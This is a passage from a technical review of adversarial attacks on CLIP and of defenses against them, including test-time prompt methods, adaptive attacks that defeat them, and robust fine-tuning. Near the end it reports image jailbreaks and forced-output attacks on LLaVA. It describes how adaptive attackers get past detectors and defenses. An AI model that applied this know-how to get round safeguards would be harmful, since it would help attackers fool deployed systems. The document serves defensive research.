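| Passes the features through a layer defined by a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes at once (Hedge Defense) | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
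| Changes the image until a detector rates it as clean | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Changes the image using a contrastive loss on altered copies | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Takes one gradient step on the image, guided by an extra network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Changes the image until two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrects the network's internal activations* | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
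| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

(*At a budget of 2/255. When Croce and colleagues repeated the original test, they got 34.5%.)

All nine scores fell. The first five defenses run on networks that were already robust, and none of them improved on the network alone. The last four run on networks with little or no robustness, and their average score fell from 59% to 14%. R-TPT is in a similar position to these four because standard CLIP has almost no robustness, so any robustness R-TPT achieves has to come from the test-time step. The result for the generative model shows that such a step can provide some robustness, though only about half as much as the original paper reported.

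The defense that raises confidence in the predicted class couldn't correct any mistakes, because it doesn't change the prediction. It stopped the attacks only by flattening the loss. R-TPT's entropy loss also makes predictions more confident. It can change the prediction because it works on several views, but near-certain predictions would still give an adaptive attacker weak gradients.

### What a fair test has to account for

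The most effective attack differed from one defense to the next, so Croce and colleagues recommend a set of checks instead of a standard attack. In general terms, a fair test should do the following:

1. Attack the final answer of the whole defense.
2. Average over the random choices, or fix them to see how much they contribute. Fixing them lowered the accuracy of the contrastive defense from 58.4% to 56.4%.
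3. Include attacks that need no gradients, in case the gradients are misleading.
4. Compare the result with the underlying model's accuracy under a strong attack of its own.
5. Check that the adaptive attack does more damage than the static one. If it doesn't, the attack has probably failed.

AutoAttack doesn't meet these requirements by itself because, as Croce and colleagues note, its default settings suit static models. When it fails to fool the model, it returns the original image, and when it succeeds, it doesn't try to make the mistake more confident. A tester who runs AutoAttack on the undefended model and then feeds the resulting images to the defense is therefore partly testing on clean images. With the differential-equation layer, accuracy was 60.9% on images from AutoAttack and 52.2% on images from an attack that kept raising the loss.

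This could explain why TAPT averages 53.8% under AutoAttack but only 48.1% under PGD, which should be the weaker attack. If Wang and colleagues computed the AutoAttack images on the fixed prompts with default settings, then the roughly 17% of images on which the attack failed would have reached TAPT unaltered. Many of the others would have been only just misclassified, and a small change to the prompt could correct them.

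### Adaptive tests on CLIP

Few researchers have run adaptive attacks on CLIP's test-time defenses. The main results come from Wang and colleagues, Kim and Um, and Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*. ATAC corrects the image embedding and TTC adds a counter-perturbation to the image, so neither adapts a prompt. The last two columns give robust accuracy under ordinary PGD and under the adaptive attack.

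| Defense | Encoder and data | What the attack takes into account | Budget | Static | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAPT | 11 datasets | that the defense adapts to its input | not stated | 48.1% | 50.1% |
| TAPT | 11 datasets | CLIP's loss and TAPT's alignment loss | not stated | 48.1% | 46.3% |
| SS-TPT | ResNet50, Caltech101 | the whole defense | 1/255 | 81.0% | 69.3% |
| SS-TPT | ResNet50, textures | the whole defense | 1/255 | 34.6% | 22.1% |
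| TTC | ViT-B/32, six datasets | the whole defense | 4/255 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | ViT-B/32, six datasets | the whole defense | 4/255 | 76.7% | 7.2% |

TAPT's static score is for ViT-B/16 at 1/255, which is probably the setting of its adaptive tests too.

### TAPT

TAPT seems to resist attacks best, but its tests were the least demanding. The attack that Wang and colleagues call "defense-aware" randomly varies the image while computing the perturbation, to make the perturbation work on more than one version of the model. It uses nothing specific to TAPT, and it did slightly less damage than ordinary PGD. By the fifth check above, TAPT's result against this attack is not evidence of robustness.

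Wang and colleagues' stronger attack lowers accuracy to 46.3%. It has the largest effect on satellite images, where accuracy is 29.5%, compared with 39.6% under the defense-aware attack. They call it a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full access to the model's parameters. In the re-tests of the nine earlier defenses, the attacker also knew about the test-time optimization and attacked through it. As described, the attack on TAPT combines CLIP's ordinary loss with the alignment loss. It omits the entropy loss, which contributed more than twice as much robustness as alignment when each was used alone. Wang and colleagues also do not mention attacking the answer that TAPT gives after updating its prompt.

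Wang and colleagues also say that this attack was much slower to converge, which is a reason to run it for longer, but the supplement doesn't give the number of rounds. They conclude that TAPT puts attackers in a dilemma, because ignoring the defense leaves its robustness intact and accounting for it makes the attack less effective. But in their own results, the attack that accounted for part of the defense did the most damage, although it took more computing time.

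### SS-TPT and R-TPT

The test of SS-TPT is closer to fair. Kim and Um attacked the final weighted vote, backpropagated through the whole defense, and averaged over ten random draws per round. SS-TPT lost about 12 points on each dataset. It still did far better than undefended CLIP, whose accuracy under ordinary PGD is 5.2% on Caltech101 and 2.1% on textures.

The attack used only seven rounds and one starting point, though, so more of either might lower the scores further. Kim and Um also ran it only at 1/255. At 4/255, the budget in their ViT-B/16 experiments, they report only a static score for SS-TPT.

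Most of SS-TPT's advantage over a plain average of the views disappeared too. Its lead shrank from 13.1 points to 2.4 on Caltech101, and from 8.8 to 2.1 on textures. These small leads don't show which defense is more robust, because the attack targeted SS-TPT in both cases. An attack designed for the plain average would probably lower the plain average's score as well.

The same caution applies to R-TPT, whose accuracy under this attack fell from 69.3% to 66.2% on Caltech101 and from 27.1% to 18.9% on textures. The perturbations were made to fool a different defense, and such results can be misleading. For example, TTC's accuracy on Caltech101 rose from 47.4% under ordinary PGD to 54.5% under the supposedly stronger attack.

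Sheng and colleagues report no adaptive attack on R-TPT. They test it against several other attacks, but these vary the search method and not what the attacker knows. On flowers, R-TPT keeps 51.9% accuracy under PGD but 49.2% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Croce and colleagues list single-step attacks that beat multi-step ones among the signs of overestimated robustness. Against undefended CLIP, PGD is the stronger attack, leaving 0.0% accuracy compared with 4.8%. PGD probably does worse against R-TPT because its extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to undefended CLIP, which makes it less effective on R-TPT's random views.

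R-TPT's robustness to an attacker who knows the defense is therefore unknown. It is probably well below its score under the static attack, because most of R-TPT's protection comes from random views, which that attack did not account for.

### ATAC and TTC

ATAC makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated, and computes the difference between each copy's embedding and the original's. For an attacked image, these differences tend to point in the same direction. If they do, ATAC moves the original's embedding a long way in the direction that should undo the attack. If the differences are scattered, it leaves the embedding unchanged.

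Under ordinary PGD at 4/255, ATAC averages 80.9% robust accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 33.1% for R-TPT and 19.7% for TTC. But its accuracy on clean images is only 60.2%. On a dataset of photographs from 211 countries, it classifies 16.5% of the clean images correctly and 65.6% of the attacked ones, although an attack should not raise accuracy.

Su and Balogh attribute this to PGD's use of the correct label. PGD pushes the embedding away from the true class, so reversing the push leads back to the true class, even for images that CLIP would have misclassified without an attack. To test the explanation, they raised the attack budget to 127.5/255, which should have brought accuracy down to about the level of guessing. Instead, ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.4% to 88.7%.

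*ReACT-CLIP* describes the same kind of inflation in other test-time defenses and proposes correcting for it by counting an attacked image as a success only if undefended CLIP classified the clean version correctly. The inflation was largest on datasets where CLIP does poorly, because they contain the most images that a defense can correct by accident.

Attackers can remove much of ATAC's advantage without knowing it exists. When Su and Balogh switched from an attack that moves away from the right class to one that aims for a particular wrong class, ATAC's average accuracy fell from 81.4% to 35.4% at the same budget. An attacker who knew the copies, the threshold and the size of the correction lowered it to 7.2% on a partly different set of six datasets. A second adaptive attack, which tried to keep ATAC from making its correction, lowered it to 24.3%.

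Each score is a multiple of 1/240, so the adaptive tests probably used 240 images per dataset. The scores are therefore imprecise, but the drop is far too large to be chance. TTC's drop to 1.3% is harder to interpret because the adaptive test lists a counter-perturbation budget of 2/255, half its budget in the static test, and this weaker setting may explain some of the loss. The drop is still unsurprising, because *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, the paper that introduced TTC, names adaptive attacks as a limitation. It also calls Hedge Defense its closest relative, and Hedge Defense is one of the nine defenses that failed their re-test.

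These results don't transfer directly to prompt methods. ATAC always makes the same five copies, which an attacker can reproduce exactly, while R-TPT's views are random. But both defenses rely on alterations to disrupt the perturbation, and Su and Balogh suspect that their stronger attack worked by finding perturbations that the alterations disrupt less, a mechanism that isn't specific to ATAC.

### Defenses with a switch

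*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) reports that the robustness of six recent CLIP test-time defenses is substantially overestimated and that they fail under basic adaptive attacks. The abstract does not name the defenses, but it describes a feature they share. Each takes a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, and uses it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction. The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD, targets this measurement without needing the full gradient through the defense. It markedly reduced robustness in experiments on 13 datasets.

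ATAC and TTC both have a switch of this kind. So does at least one prompt method, TTP, which learns a border only for images that its detector flags. If an adversarial image gets past the detector, the model processes it without the border, so the argument against switches applies to TTP too.

R-TPT, TAPT and SS-TPT treat every image the same way, so the finding is not direct evidence about them. However, R-TPT and SS-TPT rely on a weaker version of the same assumption, since both give less weight to views whose embeddings lie far from the rest. Kim and Um acknowledge that several corrupted views could cluster together, behave consistently and so receive high weights. They call this case rare, and it may well be under static attacks, but an adaptive attacker would try to cause it.

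### Would a real attacker know, or bother?

Defenders reply that adaptive tests assume too much. Sheng and colleagues, for example, argue that attackers don't know the victim's algorithm. Su and Balogh count the effort required to attack ATAC as a further benefit of the defense.

The argument about attackers' knowledge holds when they have no particular target. Someone who perturbs images against public CLIP and posts them online, hoping to fool whatever system picks them up, is running a static attack, so static scores are the right measure of the damage. The argument could also hold for a company that keeps its defense secret and doesn't let strangers submit images freely.

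It is much weaker for a published defense in wide use. Even a good guess about the defense helps an attacker. Kim and Um tried an attack that randomly varies the image, which an attacker might choose after merely suspecting that the defense uses altered copies. It ran for twice as many rounds as their ordinary PGD and lowered SS-TPT's accuracy on Caltech101 from 81.0% to 75.2%, about half of the loss under the fully informed attack. An attacker who can submit images may not need to guess. Against the confidence-raising defense in the earlier re-tests, 10,000 queries that returned only the predicted class were enough to lower accuracy to that of the undefended network.

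The time an attack takes depends on the defense and on how many images the attacker wants to alter. The attack on ATAC took 0.65 seconds per image, so a thousand images would take 11 minutes, which is too short to deter an attacker. SS-TPT takes longer to attack. Seven rounds with ten draws each require running the defense 70 times, which takes roughly 50 seconds per image at Kim and Um's 0.74 seconds per run, not counting the gradients. A million images would take about 600 days on one GPU, but 50 seconds would hardly matter to someone who wants to get a single picture past a filter.

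The defender must run the extra computation on every image, attacked or not. High computational demands therefore protect against mass attacks better than against targeted ones. They also slow researchers, who would need about a day and a half to test all 2,465 Caltech101 images at the same rate. This may be one reason why adaptive results for prompt methods cover so few datasets and such small budgets.

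## Prompt tuning compared with adversarial fine-tuning

Test-time defenses slow down every prediction, and attackers who plan for them may get around them. Adversarial fine-tuning instead changes the image encoder's weights once, before deployment. The result is an ordinary network that runs as fast as the original CLIP, and evaluators can test its robustness by attacking it directly. The practical question for prompt tuning is whether it can replace this training or only add to it.

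### Three ways to retrain the encoder

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) uses the same min-max formula as APT, but it adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ and leaves the class vectors $w_k$ fixed. If $\phi_\theta(x)$ is the encoder's raw output, before scaling to length 1, TeCoA solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(\phi_\theta(x'), w_y)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(\phi_\theta(x'), w_k)/\tau)}\right]$$

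*Robust CLIP* points out two weaknesses in the loss. First, it contains only the class names of the training set, so it does not constrain how images relate to other names. Text prompts overfit for the same reason. Second, the loss does not depend on the length of the embedding, so training can change that length freely. This harms systems that use the raw embedding, though not classification.

PMG-AFT, from 2024, keeps a copy of the original CLIP as a guide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, add two terms to TeCoA's loss. With $p_\theta$ for the predictions of the model in training and $p_0$ for those of the original, they minimize

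$$\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta(x'), y) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta(x'),\, p_0(x')) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta(x'),\, p_\theta(x))$$

with both weights set to 1. The $\alpha$ term keeps the model close to the original CLIP, and the $\beta$ term makes its predictions for attacked and clean images agree, much as in FAP. On ViT-B/32, the $\alpha$ term raised average clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% but robust accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the $\beta$ term brought robust accuracy to 32.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

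The $\alpha$ term is a little odd because it uses the original model's prediction for the attacked image. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the attack works on both. The original model probably becomes a better guide as the two diverge, since the attack targets only the model being trained. CAPT, the prompt method that also keeps a frozen copy of CLIP, avoids the problem by giving that copy the clean image.

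FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), the method that *Robust CLIP* introduced, uses neither labels nor text. It pulls every attacked embedding toward the original model's embedding of the clean image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi_\theta(x') - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

In terms of the reachable sets described earlier, FARE shrinks each set toward the point where CLIP originally placed the image. This protects any class names, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ and any text vector $t$,

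$$|\cos(u,t) - \cos(v,t)| \le \frac{2\,\|u-v\|}{\|v\|}$$

If an attack moves an image's embedding by less than 1% of its length, the image's similarity to each class changes by less than 0.02, so a class that scores 0.04 higher than another will still score higher. FARE's robust accuracy shows that real attacks move its embeddings much further than that on many images.

*Robust CLIP* compares TeCoA and FARE on the larger ViT-L/14, training both on ImageNet and testing on 13 other datasets with two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks:

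| Encoder | Clean | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training budget. When both are trained at 4/255, FARE's lead in robust accuracy is an artifact of one dataset of tissue slides with two classes. The FARE encoder scores 50% on this dataset with or without an attack, the same as a model that always gives one answer. Without this dataset, FARE scores 31.0% and TeCoA scores 30.9%.

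Both methods took only two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP itself.

### Prompts and weights with the same loss

The cleanest comparison applies the same loss to either the weights or a visual prompt and keeps everything else the same. Wang and colleagues did this for TeCoA and PMG-AFT. They trained ViT-B/32 for ten epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 classes. The prompt combined a learned image-sized pattern with 100 tokens inside the encoder. The results are averages over 16 datasets under a ten-step PGD attack, and both training and attack used a perturbation budget of 1/255. The parameter counts are calculated from the paper's description.

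| Loss and what it adjusts | Parameters | Clean | Robust | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard CLIP) | 0 | 60.0% | 17.4% | 0 |
| TeCoA, prompt | 0.23 million | 28.5% | 18.3% | 364 |
| TeCoA, weights | 88 million | 47.0% | 27.0% | 551 |
| PMG-AFT, prompt | 0.23 million | 36.0% | 22.7% | 661 |
| PMG-AFT, weights | 88 million | 55.7% | 32.0% | 849 |

With either loss, fine-tuning the weights gives about nine points more robust accuracy and almost 20 points more clean accuracy than prompt tuning. A prompt tuned with the TeCoA loss halves clean accuracy and barely improves robust accuracy over undefended CLIP.

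The attack was weak, since undefended CLIP still scored 17.4% under it. Under AutoAttack, undefended CLIP scored 1.7%, the weights trained with TeCoA scored 10.3%, and those trained with PMG-AFT scored 17.9%. Wang and colleagues give no AutoAttack scores for the prompts.

On Tiny ImageNet, the training dataset, tuned prompts did as well as fine-tuned weights. With TeCoA, the prompt had 18.6% robust accuracy and the weights had 19.3%. With PMG-AFT, the prompt had 20.7% and the weights had 14.8%. Many of the scores seem to come from only about 500 images, so the small differences mean little. Still, the prompts evidently had enough capacity for the training classes, which is evidence against the usual explanation for their weakness, that they have too few parameters to learn robustness. They lost most of their accuracy on other datasets. On food photographs, TeCoA's prompt had 15.9% clean accuracy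 and its weights had 52.8%.

As expected, more varied training data helps the prompt. When Mao and colleagues trained TeCoA's visual prompt on all of ImageNet, it lost about 12 points of clean accuracy, compared with 31 here, and its robust accuracy came within about six points of fine-tuning's.

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, the original TeCoA paper, finds that fine-tuning beats visual prompting when the loss uses text, but visual prompting is more effective without text. This is probably because fine-tuning can change the weights so much that the image embeddings no longer match CLIP's class vectors, while a small prompt can't move the embeddings as far. FARE also fine-tunes without text, but it still works because it uses the original embeddings to keep the weights from drifting. Fine-tuning therefore seems to need a fixed reference, such as text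 or the original embeddings.

### Training and testing on the same dataset

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) compares the methods where prompts should do best, on the dataset that supplied their training images. It uses ViT-B/32 and 100 rounds of PGD at 1/255:

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| AdvPT (text prompt) | 66.7% | 44.2% |
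| Visual prompt | 74.5% | 45.4% |
| TeCoA (weights) | 85.1% | 60.7% |

Fine-tuning scores 11 and 15 points higher than the visual prompt. The prompt's disadvantage in this test extends beyond new datasets, so Wang and colleagues' result on Tiny ImageNet may not hold in general.

AdvPT's reported scores are hard to believe, since it averaged only 4.4% at the same attack budget when Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker its prompt. The AdvPT paper says its attacks are white-box by default, but a score of 66.7% would be easier to explain if the attack had used a different prompt from the model's.

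Fine-tuning needs more images to gain its advantage over prompt tuning. In the same paper, TeCoA trained on five ImageNet images per class averaged 6.4% over 15 datasets. The average rose to 15.0% with 50 images per class and 20.0% with the full training set. These scores are lower than for image attacks alone because the attack could also replace a word in the class description.

### How the gap changes under AutoAttack

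Few papers test both tuned prompts and retrained weights with AutoAttack in the same experiment, but scores from separate papers suggest a large difference between the two methods. FAP, tuned on 16 images per class from each test dataset, had 35.7% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 with ViT-B/32 but 12.7% under AutoAttack.

In *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an encoder of the same size on ImageNet. Their method aligns groups of altered images with groups of reworded class descriptions, whereas TeCoA matches one image with one description. The fine-tuned encoder averaged 61.7% clean accuracy, 43.9% under PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack at 1/255 across 15 datasets, 14 of which it had not trained on.

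The two dataset lists differ, and Dong and colleagues' list includes some easy datasets. That can hardly explain a 30-point gap under AutoAttack, especially since FAP had the advantage of training on images from every dataset it was tested on.

Results on ViT-B/16 are similar. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* presents AdvFLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP on attacked web images and their captions. With 100,000 pairs, AdvFLYP averaged 56.1% clean accuracy, 35.1% under PGD and 33.6% under AutoAttack across 14 datasets. FAP scored slightly higher under PGD, at 37.8%, but only 16.1% under AutoAttack.

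AdvFLYP's robustness seems to come from its training data. When the developers used the same kind of loss with ImageNet class names instead of web captions, neither robustness nor clean accuracy improved.

NAP-Tuning, with 48.9% under AutoAttack on ViT-B/16, is the exception among prompt methods, but it is closer to an adapter than to a prompt.

### What prompt tuning saves

A visual prompt of 0.23 million parameters is about 0.3% of the size of the image encoder, but training time does not fall in proportion. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, using the prompt cut the time per epoch by 34% with TeCoA's loss and by 22% with PMG-AFT's. Both approaches have to compute the attack, which accounts for most of the computation.

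A university laboratory can easily run adversarial fine-tuning on encoders of this size. At these speeds, ten epochs of TeCoA take about 92 minutes when tuning the weights and 61 minutes when tuning the prompt, on two RTX 3090 graphics cards. An epoch of Dong and colleagues' more elaborate method, which trains on more than a million images, takes 96 minutes on eight A100s.

Prompt tuning takes less storage than fine-tuning a separate encoder for each task, because all tasks share one encoder. Fine-tuning a single encoder for all tasks also requires storing only one copy.

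### Low-rank updates

Between a prompt and full fine-tuning lies LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, introduce AdvCLIP-LoRA, which learns such corrections by adversarial training:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; f(W_0 + BA,\, \delta)$$

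Here $f$ is the average loss and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. If $B$ is 768 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 768, they have 6,144 entries together, about 1% as many. Unlike prompt tokens, the correction $BA$ adds no computation at test time, because the defender can add it to $W_0$ once and store the sum.

AdvCLIP-LoRA adjusts the weight matrices of both encoders, so it can stabilize the image embeddings and move the class vectors at the same time. FAP is designed to do both with learned prompt tokens.

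Ghiasvand and colleagues report large gains in robustness over ordinary LoRA tuning against the fast gradient sign method and PGD on eight datasets, with little loss of clean accuracy. FAP's drop under AutoAttack shows that a good PGD score can be weak evidence of robustness for this kind of model.

The proof that training converges doesn't establish how robust the result is. It assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning it has a single peak that gradient steps reliably find. The loss of a deep network generally doesn't have this shape. The algorithm in the proof also applies one perturbation to the whole batch of images, which is a weaker training attack than a separate perturbation for each image.

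Hua and colleagues' experiment is more useful for a matched comparison of LoRA with visual tokens. On CIFAR-10, starting from standard CLIP, LoRA came within about four points of full fine-tuning and was 16 points more robust than visual tokens. All three methods failed on Caltech256.

### Comparisons that mislead

Many published tables compare prompts with fine-tuned encoders on unequal terms, often because the baseline was badly trained. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original TeCoA trained against only two PGD steps, and that ten steps with a different optimizer give better results in a fifth of the epochs. A method that beats the original TeCoA encoder may therefore owe part of its lead to better training settings. PMG-AFT's settings were also chosen for smaller datasets, so *AGFT* (2026), which trains on ImageNet, had to adjust the learning rate for a fairer comparison.

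Encoders trained with the same method can differ greatly in robustness. On STL-10, a dataset of ten everyday categories, *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports 31.9% accuracy for TeCoA under attack at 4/255. *Robust CLIP* reports 74.3% for TeCoA at the same budget, under a stronger attack. Both encoders were fine-tuned at 4/255, but the first was trained on Tiny ImageNet, while the second was a ViT-L/14 trained on ImageNet.

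Fine-tuning results also depend on the perturbation budget used in training. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, a TeCoA encoder trained at 1/255 scored 24.1% at 4/255, so a table that includes only this version understates how well fine-tuning can work.

Comparisons also often favor test-time defenses because the attack is not designed to account for them. When Su and Balogh compare R-TPT with TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE encoders trained on Tiny ImageNet, only the fine-tuned encoders face an attack computed on the exact model being evaluated. Similarly, TTC scores 51.9% on STL-10 in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, well above every fine-tuned encoder there, but it failed Su and Balogh's adaptive test, in which the attack does account for the defense.

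Ghiasvand and colleagues report higher clean accuracy for AdvCLIP-LoRA than for the prompt-tuning methods APT, FAP and ER-APT. They took the scores for those three methods from the ER-APT paper instead of running the methods themselves, so differences in training or testing could account for some of the gap. They leave prompt tuning out of their main experiments because they consider it a separate kind of technique.

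Few-shot prompts and fine-tuned encoders also tend to be trained on different data. FAP's main results come from prompts tuned on images from each test dataset, while TeCoA and FARE are usually scored on datasets they were not trained on. A higher score for the prompt in this comparison may only show that labeled images from the test dataset are useful.

### What a prompt adds to a robust encoder

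Researchers often combine prompt tuning with adversarial fine-tuning, so treating them as rivals can be misleading. APT works only on a robust backbone, so its scores measure both methods together. The fine-tuned backbone alone provides more than half of the robust accuracy of APT's best version at 1/255 (32.1 of 57.1 points) but less than half at 4/255 (10.3 of 27.0).

To contribute this much, the prompt needs labeled images of the target classes. On new classes, it can even lower robustness.

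If a defender has those labeled images, the fair comparison is between a prompt and further fine-tuning of the robust encoder on the same images. In Hua and colleagues' results, full fine-tuning was the most robust option when they started from standard CLIP, but it did worse than visual tokens when they started from a robust encoder, by about ten points on Caltech256 and three on CIFAR-10.

Full fine-tuning may have overwritten some of the robustness that the encoder had learned from ImageNet. That encoder was not a CLIP model, but the result suggests that it makes sense to train the weights once on a large and varied dataset and then tune a small set of parameters for each task.

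Newer work continues to combine the two. In *Learning Robust Vision-Language Models from Natural Latent Spaces*, Wang, Ding and Mahanti (2025) propose CoAPT, a form of adversarial prompt tuning that links the original CLIP to a target robust model. They want to gain robustness while keeping the original's performance on clean images, which they say earlier prompt defenses struggle to do.

### Using the encoder in other systems

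Many multimodal language models that answer questions about pictures also use CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, for example, passes the encoder's output through a small projection layer to a language model. It has no class vectors and doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so it can't use a prompt like APT's. A robust image encoder, however, can directly replace the original. LLaVA could in principle use visual tokens along with the encoder, but TeCoA-style losses don't constrain the embedding's length, which LLaVA's projection layer depends on.

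*Robust CLIP* tested this replacement in LLaVA-1.5 without retraining anything else. Each score in the table is an average over two image-captioning and two question-answering tasks. The captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100, so the averages aren't percentages. The last column shows how often an attacker using 10,000 attack steps could force LLaVA to output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks.

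| Image encoder in LLaVA | Clean score | Score at 4/255 | Forced sentences at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 3.3% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 0% |

FARE loses much less clean performance than TeCoA, as expected from a loss that preserves the raw embedding. Both encoders trained at 4/255 stopped all 150 attempts to make the model output a sentence chosen by the attacker. But an attacker who only wants to make the answers worse can still cut the score by more than half. FARE also makes LLaVA more prone to naming objects that aren't in the picture, though less so than TeCoA.

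Replacing LLaVA's standard CLIP encoder with a robust one helped against jailbreaks, which are images built to make the model comply with harmful requests. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests with standard CLIP, 14 with TeCoA and 15 with FARE. With unaltered images it complied with 12 to 14, so the robust encoders removed nearly all of the attack's effect. At 64/255 they removed only part of it. The paper warns that stronger attacks may do better.

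Text encoders can be reused in the same way. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder against small changes to the wording and reports that this also makes text-to-image generation and image search more robust. It trains the image and text encoders separately and doesn't test an attacker who alters both inputs together.

Preserving CLIP's original embeddings, as FARE does, makes it easy to replace the encoder without retraining the rest of the model, but it may limit robustness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) therefore drop this requirement in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They take encoders adversarially trained on web-scale image-text data and train LLaVA's projection layer and language model to work with them. Under strong attacks, this beats replacing the encoder alone by an average of 28 CIDEr points on captioning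 and 11.7 percentage points on question answering. The comparison doesn't isolate how much FARE's constraint reduces robustness, because the gain combines several changes, including larger encoders, far more adversarial training data and a language model trained to fit the encoder.

Malik and colleagues choose an encoder before the compute-intensive training. They learn a single linear map from each candidate's embeddings to CLIP's and measure how robustly images can be classified from the mapped embeddings. Encoders adversarially trained on image-text pairs did well, while those adversarially trained only on ImageNet transferred poorly. This agrees with AdvFLYP's finding that web captions are better training data than class names.

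Adversarially training LLaVA as a whole, with the attack computed through the language model, made it worse on both clean and attacked images when it used a standard CLIP encoder. With a robust encoder, the same training added 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points on question answering. According to the paper, the training adjusts the projection layer and the language model, which receive the image embeddings but can't change them. APT can't change them either, and it also failed on standard CLIP, with a few thousand learned parameters compared with LLaVA's billions. This is further evidence that the limit is set by the encoder rather than by the number of parameters that come after it.
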